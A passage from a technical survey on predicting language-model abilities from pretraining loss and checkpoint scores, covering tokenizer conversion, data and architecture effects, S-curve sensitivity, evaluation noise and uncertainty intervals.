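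A forecast for an ability near its threshold should therefore be a probability, such as a 60% chance that the ability appears before the run ends. Du and colleagues' three large models began to improve at nearly the same loss, which suggests that the threshold varies little on broad exams with thousands of questions. It probably varies more for a narrow ability, such as exploiting one type of software flaw, because there is less to average over.

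## Whether the mapping holds across data, tokenizers and architectures

A developer planning a new model usually has a mapping from earlier models, either a curve from loss to accuracy or a loss threshold such as Du and colleagues' 2.2 nats. The new model may have a different tokenizer, architecture and data mix. A new tokenizer changes the unit of the loss, which simple arithmetic can correct. New data can change the relationship between loss and ability, and if it does, the developer has to refit the mapping.

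### Converting losses between tokenizers

Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer measures an old and a new model on the same 1.2 million bytes of held-out text:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 300,000 | 250,000 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 2.20 | 2.52 |
| Total over the text (nats) | 660,000 | 630,000 |
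| Bits per byte | 0.793 | 0.757 |

The last entry is 2.52 / (0.693 × 4.8) = 0.757. Although the new model's loss per token is higher, its total loss on the text is about 5% lower, so it predicts the text better.

Loss thresholds need the same conversion. If the old models gained some ability at 2.2 nats per token, the threshold is 0.793 bits per byte, or 2.64 nats per token with the new tokenizer. The new model's loss of 2.52 is already below that. A developer who compared 2.52 with 2.2 would think the model was still far from gaining the ability. This mistake is easy to make because companies change tokenizers between generations, as OpenAI has.

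Fitted curves can also be converted to bits per byte. In Gadre and colleagues' exponential law, the loss appears only in the term $e^{-\gamma L}$, so the conversion multiplies $\gamma$ by ln 2 and by the number of bytes per token (a combined factor of 2.77 for the old tokenizer). The other two constants don't change.

To convert a loss to bits per byte, the number of bytes per token has to be measured on the same text as the loss, because a tokenizer may cut code into much shorter pieces than prose. At a loss of 2, a 2% error in that number is equivalent to 0.04 nats, more than the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. The conversion also doesn't make losses on different texts comparable, so it would not help to compare Xia and colleagues' threshold with Du and colleagues'.

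### Which changes move the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which parts of a training recipe matter. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. The checkpoints of one recipe form a curve. They then changed one part of the recipe, trained again from scratch, and looked at whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve:

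| What they changed | Options | Shift of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of The Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Minor |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine, warmup-stable-decay | Negligible |
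| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻³ | Negligible |
| Weight decay | 0.033, 0.1 | Negligible |

Llama and GPT are both transformers, but Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. It is therefore surprising that Mamba follows nearly the same curve. The result for learning-rate schedules suggests that a developer can fit this kind of curve to checkpoints in the middle of a run without cooling them down first, since the learning rate affects both losses of a checkpoint together.

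The following results are for models with about 370 million parameters after 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, and The Pile mixes web text with academic papers, code and other sources. None of the four models trained on C4. All values are losses, and the last three columns give the loss on the correct answers:

| Training data | Architecture | C4 | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
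|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.74 | 3.10 | 5.42 | 3.26 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.74 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 3.52 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.78 | 3.31 | 6.35 | 5.08 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.79 | 3.32 | 6.56 | 4.96 |

The four models predicted C4 about equally well, but training on The Pile instead of FineWeb-Edu raised the loss on MMLU answers by 1.4 to 1.8. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

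Architecture has a much smaller effect, but it can still be too large for a forecaster to ignore. The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an ARC-Easy loss 0.36 higher than its Mamba counterpart's. At about 420 million parameters, Llama's loss was again higher, by 0.46, or 9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For comparison, a 7% error in task loss was one of the two errors behind Bhagia and colleagues' 10-point miss on ARC-Challenge.

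Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found a set of published models that clearly departed from their curves. Those models used weight tying, in which the same weights convert tokens into the model's internal numbers and the final internal numbers into predictions. The researchers suspect that weight tying caused the departure but did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity translates into accuracy.

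The curves predict the loss on correct answers, and predicting a benchmark score from that loss takes a further step. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on that test fit the curve as well as its loss on any other test.

### Predicting one loss from another

The curves have a simple formula, which Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, had proposed for a single architecture:

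$$L_1 = K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1$$

- $L_0$ is the known loss and $L_1$ is the loss to predict.
- $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the floors that the two losses approach as models and data grow.
- $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants.

A developer can use the formula in three ways. In train-to-train prediction, $L_0$ is the loss of a model trained and tested on the old data, and $L_1$ is the loss of a model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from the new data and tested on that data. In train-to-test prediction, both losses come from the same model, and $L_1$ is its loss on some other text or test. In test-to-test prediction, $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the losses of two models trained on different data and evaluated on the same test.

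The exponent $\kappa$ determines whether equal reductions in $L_0$ lower $L_1$ by more or by less as $L_0$ approaches its floor, $E_0$. A small reduction in $L_0$ lowers $L_1$ by $K\kappa(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa - 1}$ times as much. Each time the gap $L_0 - E_0$ halves, this factor is multiplied by $2^{1-\kappa}$, so it falls by about a fifth when $\kappa$ is 1.3 and rises by about a quarter when $\kappa$ is 0.7. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found exponents above 1 when models trained on web text with little code had to predict code, so further progress on web text helped less and less. For most multiple-choice tests the exponent was below 1, and each further reduction in training loss lowered the test loss by more.

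One study trained 528 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, some all code and others with almost none, and ran each to the end of its learning-rate schedule. Between pairs of datasets, the exponent ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and $K$ from 0.55 to 1.72. The curves extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, which used 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

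This reduces the number of training runs needed to study a change of data. With 88 runs on the old data and only eight on the new, fitting a new scaling law to the eight alone gave an R² between 0.45 and 0.975 on the complete set of new runs, depending on the dataset. Translating the old scaling law with the formula gave at least 0.986 for every dataset, almost as good as training all 88 models on the new data.

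Predicting how a large model trained on new data will do on a test is harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues assumed that the developer had already trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, and predicted the loss of an equally large model trained on each of the other five datasets. The table shows the average error as a share of the actual loss on correct answers:

| Test | Using the old model's training loss | Using the old model's test loss | Extrapolating from small runs on the new data | Assuming that nothing changes |
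|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and math | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

The last column shows how much the data matter, since the models compared had the same size and compute. Using the old model's training loss is modestly better than extrapolating from small runs. The old model's test loss is sometimes a much worse guide because losses on small tests are noisy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect their method to fail where the two floors are poorly estimated, a weakness it shares with extrapolation from a prefix.

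### Tests with the data held fixed

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues named the pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. It means that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same perplexity, even if nobody can predict those abilities. They took the idea mainly from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but also checked it in a case of their own.

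Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the scale of the model's internal values steady. The original design put these layers after each block (post-norm), and most current models put them before it (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues trained both designs with hundreds of combinations of settings, at sizes from 4 to 134 million parameters. When they plotted accuracy against loss on a few tests, such as ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend. This extends the correspondence from loss on the correct answers to accuracy, but only for small models on tests easy enough for them.

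Qin and colleagues tested something closer to a change of data. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on original text plus repeated copies or paraphrases of it. A small language model made the paraphrases by rewriting each document up to 16 times, as questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or math problems. When they plotted average accuracy over five tests against loss on held-out text in bits per byte, all the runs fell on a single curve. The same was true of the loss on reference answers to harder tests, including GSM8K and HumanEval, on which models this small score close to zero.

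Paraphrasing left the curve in place, but removing duplicates from The Pile moved it. A likely reason is that some sources contain many more duplicates than others, so deduplication changes the proportions of a dataset. Qin and colleagues repeated or rewrote samples of a single corpus, Dolma-3, which kept the mix of subjects about the same. Their result therefore applies to a developer who repeats or rewrites existing data, but not to one who buys new data. Averages over several tests can also hide differences on individual tests.

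### Equal loss with different results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that models with the same loss can differ in what they have learned. They used artificial text for which they could calculate the true probability of every token, and therefore the lowest possible loss. Most of their models learned to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Liu and colleagues tested these models mainly with a linear probe, which means freezing the model and training a simple classifier on its internal activity. In the two tasks below, the classifier had to recover parts of a sentence's hidden grammatical structure:

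| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities has the lowest possible loss but performs worst on the later tasks. Larger models also beat smaller ones at nearly the same loss, and accuracy on those tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in training, which moves the weights towards "flat" regions, where small changes barely affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the later tasks.

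This finding is less relevant to base models than it seems. Two models that give every token its true probability also give the same answers when prompted with text like their training data. They differ only in their internal activations, which matters once someone fine-tunes the models or trains a classifier on those activations. Liu and colleagues also found the effect to be strongest at the lowest possible loss, and real pretraining runs end well above that.

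In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found a case where translation scores fell while the loss improved. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in one or two languages, fine-tuned its checkpoints on translation, and measured BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. When the pretraining text was half English and half French, more of it always improved English-to-French translation. With English, German or Romanian text alone, BLEU sometimes fell as pretraining went on, but this did not happen with French alone.

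The loss that kept improving was measured on the translation task after fine-tuning, so the failure was in the last step, from task loss to task score. Isik and colleagues attribute it to a poor match between the pretraining data and the task, and define a match score based on the shares of the two languages. English-only text gets 0.7 and an even mix gets 1. But models pretrained only on French or Romanian had a match score of zero for English-to-German translation and still improved smoothly. A poor match can therefore lead to this failure but doesn't always, and a developer can't use the match score to predict when it will happen.

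The strongest evidence against the correspondence comes from chemistry. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in hidden symbols in text strings that describe molecules. They then fine-tuned or probed the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV. In one experiment, they tracked a 4.9-million-parameter model through four passes over the same data, and its loss fell throughout. Performance after fine-tuning stopped improving early in the run. Under a linear probe, checkpoints with lower loss tended to do worse on 26 of the 36 tasks. The flatness measure that had worked for Liu and colleagues did not reliably predict the results either.

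Lower loss usually went with better results across models of different sizes, but loss was a less reliable guide within the run, where performance peaked before the end of the first pass through the data. One possible explanation is that a string of chemical symbols doesn't state whether the molecule works as a drug, so a model can get better at completing strings without learning which molecules work. By contrast, ordinary text often contains the answers to the questions people ask language models.

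### What each study held fixed

The results conflict less once they are sorted by training data and by how the researchers tested the models:

| Study | Same training data? | Further training before the test? | Did loss track results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, new architecture or tokenizer | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, new data | No | No | No |
| Lourie and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
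| Qin and colleagues | Same corpus, repeated or rewritten | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isik and colleagues | Yes, along each curve | Yes | Not always |
| Sagawa and Kojima | Yes, within the run | Yes | Often not |

Loss predicted capabilities well when the training data stayed the same and researchers tested the models without further training. With unchanged data, it failed only after further training, where the results depend on the model's internal activity as well as its predictions. The data matter even without further training because loss is an average. Two models can have the same average loss on web text while one is better at factual passages and the other at casual conversation, largely because of their training data.

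The studies with further training also used unusual models, which weakens the comparison. Most of the models filled in hidden tokens, and Isik and colleagues' model had a separate encoder for the input. Evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. Loss still predicted performance well after fine-tuning in Snell and colleagues' experiments, but not in Yano and colleagues' comparison of models trained with and without learning-rate decay. A mapping that holds for base models may therefore fail for fine-tuned models, even if the data stay the same.

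### Changing the recipe between generations

A developer who keeps the data but changes the architecture, optimizer or tokenizer can start from the old mapping, with loss converted to bits per byte. The gap on ARC-Easy and the models with tied weights are still reasons to train a few small models with the new design and check that they fall on the old curve.

A change in training data requires a new mapping from loss to capabilities. Without one, comparing models by their loss on general text can be nearly useless. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on web text, and the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' scores on six hard reasoning tests. The models also differed in post-training, so differences in training data explain only part of the mismatch.

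The mapping to accuracy carries over better if it starts from a model's loss on correct answers instead of its loss on general text. If new data make a model better at science questions, its loss on the correct answers will fall too, so only the relationship between that loss and accuracy has to stay the same. Meta relied on this when it included Llama 2 models, which had different training data and a different tokenizer, in its ARC-Challenge forecast for Llama 3.

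Abilities that appear only past a threshold are harder to predict on new data. Eight small runs may be enough to translate a scaling law to the new data, but if the small models all score at chance, they can't show where the threshold has moved. A developer could fine-tune small models trained on the new data, as Snell and colleagues did with theirs, or wait for the new run's checkpoints to rise above chance.

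The direction of the error matters for safety. If the new data contain more material relevant to an ability, such as more code when the ability is finding security flaws, the ability will probably appear at a higher general loss than before. A developer who waits for loss to fall to the old threshold would then learn of the ability too late. The same can happen within a single run when the data mix changes partway through.

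## How small loss errors become large accuracy errors

The mapping from loss to accuracy is an S-curve. On its steep part, an error of a few hundredths of a nat in the loss forecast can shift the accuracy forecast by several points, even if the data stay the same and the mapping still holds.

### The slope of the mapping

Write the mapping as

$$\text{Acc}(L) = c + \frac{u-c}{1+e^{k(L-m)}}$$

where $c$ is the accuracy from guessing, $u$ is the ceiling, $m$ is the loss at the midpoint and $k$ is the steepness per nat.

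If the final loss differs from the forecast by a small amount $\Delta L$, the curve is nearly straight over that distance. The error in accuracy is then roughly the slope times the error in loss:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} \approx \text{Acc}'(L)\,\Delta L = -k\,(u-c)\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta L$$

Here $p$ is the model's accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1. The product $p(1-p)$ peaks at 1/4 when $p = 1/2$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

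Suppose accuracy on a hypothetical four-option test follows a logistic curve in loss, falling from a ceiling of 100% to chance at 25%, with a steepness of 15 per nat and a midpoint of 2.20 nats. The slope at the midpoint is 15 × 0.75 / 4, or 2.8 points of accuracy for every 0.01 nats. A final loss of 2.18 gives an accuracy of about 68%, 2.20 gives 62.5% and 2.23 gives 54%. A loss difference of 0.05 nats, about 2%, therefore changes accuracy by 14 points.

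The same error hardly matters far from the midpoint. The table uses an error of 0.03 nats, the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher:

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.03 lower | Accuracy if the loss is 0.03 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| 2.00 | 96.4% | 97.7% | 94.6% |
| 2.20 | 62.5% | 70.8% | 54.2% |
| 2.40 | 28.6% | 30.4% | 27.3% |
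| 2.50 | 25.8% | 26.3% | 25.5% |

The straight-line rule is inaccurate for larger loss errors. When a forecast puts a model just above chance, the rule dangerously underestimates how far accuracy could exceed the forecast and overestimates how far it could fall short. At a predicted loss of 2.40, for example, the rule converts an error of 0.1 nats into 5 points of accuracy in either direction. On the actual curve, a loss 0.1 nats lower than predicted would raise accuracy by 10 points, while a loss 0.1 nats higher would reduce it by only 3 points.

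Real curves can be less steep than this one. On the curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for MMLU, accuracy changes by at most 0.9 points for each 0.01 bits per byte of task loss. But task loss is also harder to predict. A 7% error in task loss, which they had on ARC-Challenge, would move their MMLU forecast for the 7B model by about 4 points.

### Small differences in loss and large differences in compute

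Loss forecasts can look better than they are because people often state the error as a percentage of the total loss, although only the part above the floor $E$ responds to compute. If that part falls as $C^{-a}$, two runs with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ differ in compute by a factor of

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1-E}{L_2-E}\right)^{1/a}$$

Suppose the loss is 0.30 nats above the floor and that gap shrinks as a power law in compute with exponent 0.15. Lowering the loss by 0.02 nats then takes (0.30/0.28)^(1/0.15), or about 1.6, times as much compute. At a total loss of 2.2, a forecast that misses by 0.02 nats is off by less than 1%, but the error is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 60%. When the loss is only 0.15 nats above the floor, the same 0.02 nat reduction takes 2.6 times as much compute. These factors are approximate because the floor is poorly known.

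Lourie and colleagues similarly warn that extrapolating the loss from small models compounds small errors, even when the scaling law is real. They recommend instead using small-scale experiments to understand a design qualitatively.

### Uncertainty in the mapping itself

The discussion so far has treated the curve as exactly known. In practice, the developer estimates its midpoint and steepness from weaker models and assumes that both values still hold for the final model.

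An error in the midpoint changes the predicted accuracy as much as an equal error in the loss, because both enter the formula only through the difference $L - m$. If the fitted midpoint is 2.20 but the true one is 2.17, a perfect loss forecast of 2.20 still gives an accuracy 8 points too high. An error in the steepness has no effect at the midpoint and a larger effect where the curve bends toward its upper and lower limits.

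*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* isolates this part of the error by giving S-curves the true loss of each later checkpoint instead of a forecast. The curves' accuracy predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. Among the better-known tests, the average error ranged from 1.6 points on Social IQa to 6.5 on BoolQ. The average error was about four times higher on Pythia and a hybrid OLMo model than on new seeds of the models used for fitting. Pythia and the hybrid model differed from those models in data and architecture.

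A close fit doesn't rule out this error. Bhagia and colleagues' curves had average errors of 0.4% to 2.6% on the data used to fit them, but the ARC-Challenge prediction for the 7B model was off by 7.6%. Krajewski and colleagues found that two-step fits often matched the data used for fitting better than their direct law did, but extrapolated worse.

The curve's midpoint is hardest to locate when all the small models are on its flat part. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Marin's Delphi models, which score close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reaches about 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs). The largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scored 25.9%. An S-curve of accuracy against compute, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, underestimated this score by 13 points. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs reduced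 the error by only one point.

One remedy is to make the test easier in small steps, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, so one formula can relate accuracy to both help and compute. In the best version, a stronger model that has seen the solution also influences each token. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, this version predicted a score within 3 points of the actual one. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs reference solutions or a stronger model, and a developer may have neither for a new dangerous ability.

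### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

The scores that forecasters try to predict are noisy too. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of seven models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, on nine kinds of task, mostly in Japanese. Scores rose over the long run, but on every kind of task except translation they kept fluctuating until the end of training. Answers to individual questions switched back and forth between right and wrong. The larger models were not consistently steadier.

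Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter run, the standard deviation of the model's scores was 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 2.1 on exams and 0.5 on math word problems. It was 0.6 for the average over all tasks. Some of this variation must be real improvement, since the model was still learning.

Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to about 0.4 points and that of multiple-choice questions from 2.9 to about 2.5. It also raised the scores slightly. Averaging ten independent scores would cut the standard deviation by two-thirds, so the smaller reduction here suggests that neighbouring checkpoints share much of their deviation.

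Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared such swings with the differences that a test should detect. Their noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last checkpoints, and their signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of models trained with similar compute. They divide each by the average score, then divide signal by noise. The table shows the ratio at the four sizes of OLMo 2, with noise from the last 30 checkpoints:

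| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| BoolQ | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| HumanEval | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

At 13B, the best and worst models on BoolQ were only 1.2 standard deviations apart, so a single checkpoint is weak evidence of which is better. HellaSwag becomes less useful as models grow because their scores converge. MBPP is nearly useless at the smallest size because the scores are low and erratic.

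Noisier tests also had larger forecast errors. Across 30 tasks, the correlation between noise and the error of a two-step forecast for the 13B model was 0.65. Heineman and colleagues argue that noise limits how accurate a forecast can be, and that when a forecast's error is smaller than the noise, the extra accuracy is due to luck.

Averaging the scores of the last checkpoints of each small model improved the forecasts of loss on the correct answers for 20 of the 30 tasks. For GSM8K, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.9%. Forecasting bits per byte instead of accuracy also reduced the percentage error on 73% of the tests. But a developer who needs the accuracy still has to convert that forecast using the S-curve, and where the curve is steep, a small error in the forecast becomes a large error in accuracy.

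### Variation between seeds

Two runs with the same recipe can end with different scores because of their random starting weights or the order of their data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this with ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 between seeds. Models with similar scores can therefore have different strengths, so a forecast for a narrow skill can't rely on the stability of scores on a broad test.

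Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had loss spikes and ended with clearly worse scores. van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs by sorting checkpoints into five states according to statistics of the weights, such as their average size. The two runs followed unusual paths through these states long before their scores dropped. But the states predicted a run's final score reliably only when they covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run. The method was fitted to ten runs at the largest size, so even this limited result is based on two failed runs.

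The text a model has yet to see can change its test scores even near the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three completions of one 1.6-billion-parameter model's training run from the 90% point, each on different text from the same source. The resulting models scored 75.1%, 73.9% and 73.8% on ARC-Easy, and 64.8%, 63.1% and 63.4% on CommonsenseQA, though their averages over ten tests varied only from 55.5% to 55.7%. At the 90% point, nobody could have reliably forecast the ARC-Easy or CommonsenseQA score to within half a point.

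Few developers can afford to repeat a large run to measure how much its scores vary with the seed and data order. Heineman and colleagues estimate this variation from the swings between late checkpoints of a single run, which costs less. In 20 runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, tests with larger swings between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86).

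### The sampling error of a test

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong questions as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval as $s \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$. For a model that scores 50%, the margin is 9.8 points with 100 questions, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

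Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, compared this margin with the variation between seeds. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. The last two columns are averages over the checkpoints of all ten runs:

| Test | Questions | Final score | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% sampling margin |
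|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.2 | 8.3 |

The ten models' scores vary less across seeds than the sampling margin suggests because all ten answered the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. A developer who forecasts the score on one fixed test needs to allow for prediction noise and for variation between runs. If the score stands for a wider ability, such as finding flaws in software that is not on the test, the developer also needs to allow for data noise.

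The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Asking each question several times reduces the noise in the answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, four attempts per question halve the variance, and more attempts can remove at most two-thirds of it.

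Small tests need a different formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using Miller's approach, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions. If a model fails all 20, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model could never succeed. An exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 17%. Tests of dangerous abilities are often small because experts have to write each task, so using Miller's formula on them could make a model look safer than the evidence allows.

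### Combining the sources by simulation

A developer can combine all these uncertainties by simulating the forecast many times:

1. Draw a final loss from the range that the loss forecast allows.
2. Draw a midpoint and a steepness for the S-curve. They should come as a pair, because errors in the two are usually related. One way is to refit the curve to a random resample of the past runs.
3. Compute the accuracy from the curve.
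4. Add random noise for the seed, the checkpoint and the test.
5. After 10,000 repetitions, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the invented test, suppose the loss forecast is 2.20 and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The predicted accuracy is 62.5%, with these intervals:

| Sources of error included | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Final loss (standard deviation 0.02 nats) | 52% to 73% |
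| And the midpoint (0.02 nats) | 48% to 77% |
| And the steepness (3 per nat) | 47% to 78% |
| And run noise of 1 point and a 500-question test | 47% to 78% |

The last step changes almost nothing because variances add, not standard deviations. The test contributes a standard deviation of 2.2 points and the curve and loss together contribute about 8, so a longer test would not help much here. At a predicted loss of 2.40, the same errors in loss, midpoint and steepness give a lopsided interval of 26% to 37% around a forecast of 29%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the steepness.

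Resampling alone makes the interval too narrow. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that resampling captures uncertainty in the fitted curve but not how far a new run might fall from that curve. The paper instead uses conformal prediction, which builds the interval from the errors of actual predictions. Those predictions must extrapolate in the same direction as the forecast. To forecast a larger run, for example, a developer could fit the curve to small runs and record its errors on medium-sized ones. A basic 95% interval of this kind needs at least 19 such errors, and few developers can set aside 19 large runs for this purpose.

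More data for the fit may not narrow the interval much either. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a statistical model to scores from two public leaderboards and gives 95% intervals for each benchmark. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores, and most were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) were wide. These were wide mainly because models differed in ways the formula could not explain, rather than because of errors in its estimated constants.

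### Which tasks allow a narrow interval

A forecast should include a range, list the sources of error the range covers, and be checked against past runs. The transformer in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* produces ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes, and they came close to that target, containing 77.6%. The range for a single test should never be narrower than the variation between runs. In Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, that variation alone is about ±0.4 points on HellaSwag, ±1.6 on ARC-Challenge and ±4 on COPA.

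Narrow intervals for predicted accuracy are realistic on broad tests with thousands of questions, where small models already score above chance and the expected loss is far from the steepest part of the curve relating loss to accuracy. They are usually realistic for averages over many tests too, though TriviaQA alone had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the average of the knowledge tests at every size of OLMo 2. Narrow intervals aren't justified when past scores show no trend, reverse direction or jump suddenly, as they did on most of the 46 tests that Lourie and colleagues examined. They also aren't justified for small tests of a single skill near its threshold, which include many tests of dangerous abilities.

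When a decision depends on whether a model crosses a limit, the probability of crossing it is more useful than a predicted score. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model requires extra safeguards at 70% accuracy. The central forecast of 62.5% is below that limit, but about one in six simulated outcomes is above it.

Nearing the end of the run is not enough to settle that probability, because the error in the final loss forecast shrinks but the uncertainty about the midpoint remains. Even with a perfect loss forecast, that uncertainty would leave an interval of 52% to 73%. To narrow the interval further, the developer needs scores from the run's own checkpoints.

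## Forecasting task scores directly from checkpoints

Besides a checkpoint's average loss, developers can use its test scores so far, the probabilities it gives to individual tokens and its internal activity. Several recent methods predict test scores from these.

### A network trained on past runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a transformer, NeuNeu, on past runs to predict how test scores develop. Its first input is a run's accuracy on one task at each checkpoint so far, with the amount of compute between checkpoints. Its second is the probability that the model being trained gives to each correct token in a sample of 256,000 tokens of web text. These probabilities show how unevenly the model's errors are spread over the tokens, which the average loss does not. NeuNeu predicts five quantiles of the accuracy at a chosen later point, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and the middle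 one is the forecast.

NeuNeu was trained on 144 runs from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of models trained on different datasets. The runs covered 24 datasets and six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and included scores on 66 tasks. Training NeuNeu took about two hours on one GPU.

In the tests, NeuNeu received the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves that used the true later losses. Those curves had no scores from the run they were predicting, and such scores seem to matter most. A version of NeuNeu that used only past scores achieved about 90% of the improvement. Adding the average loss to it didn't help, and the token probabilities accounted for the other 10%. But having early scores isn't enough, since LC-PFN also received them,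 but had learned from artificial curves and did worse than NeuNeu.

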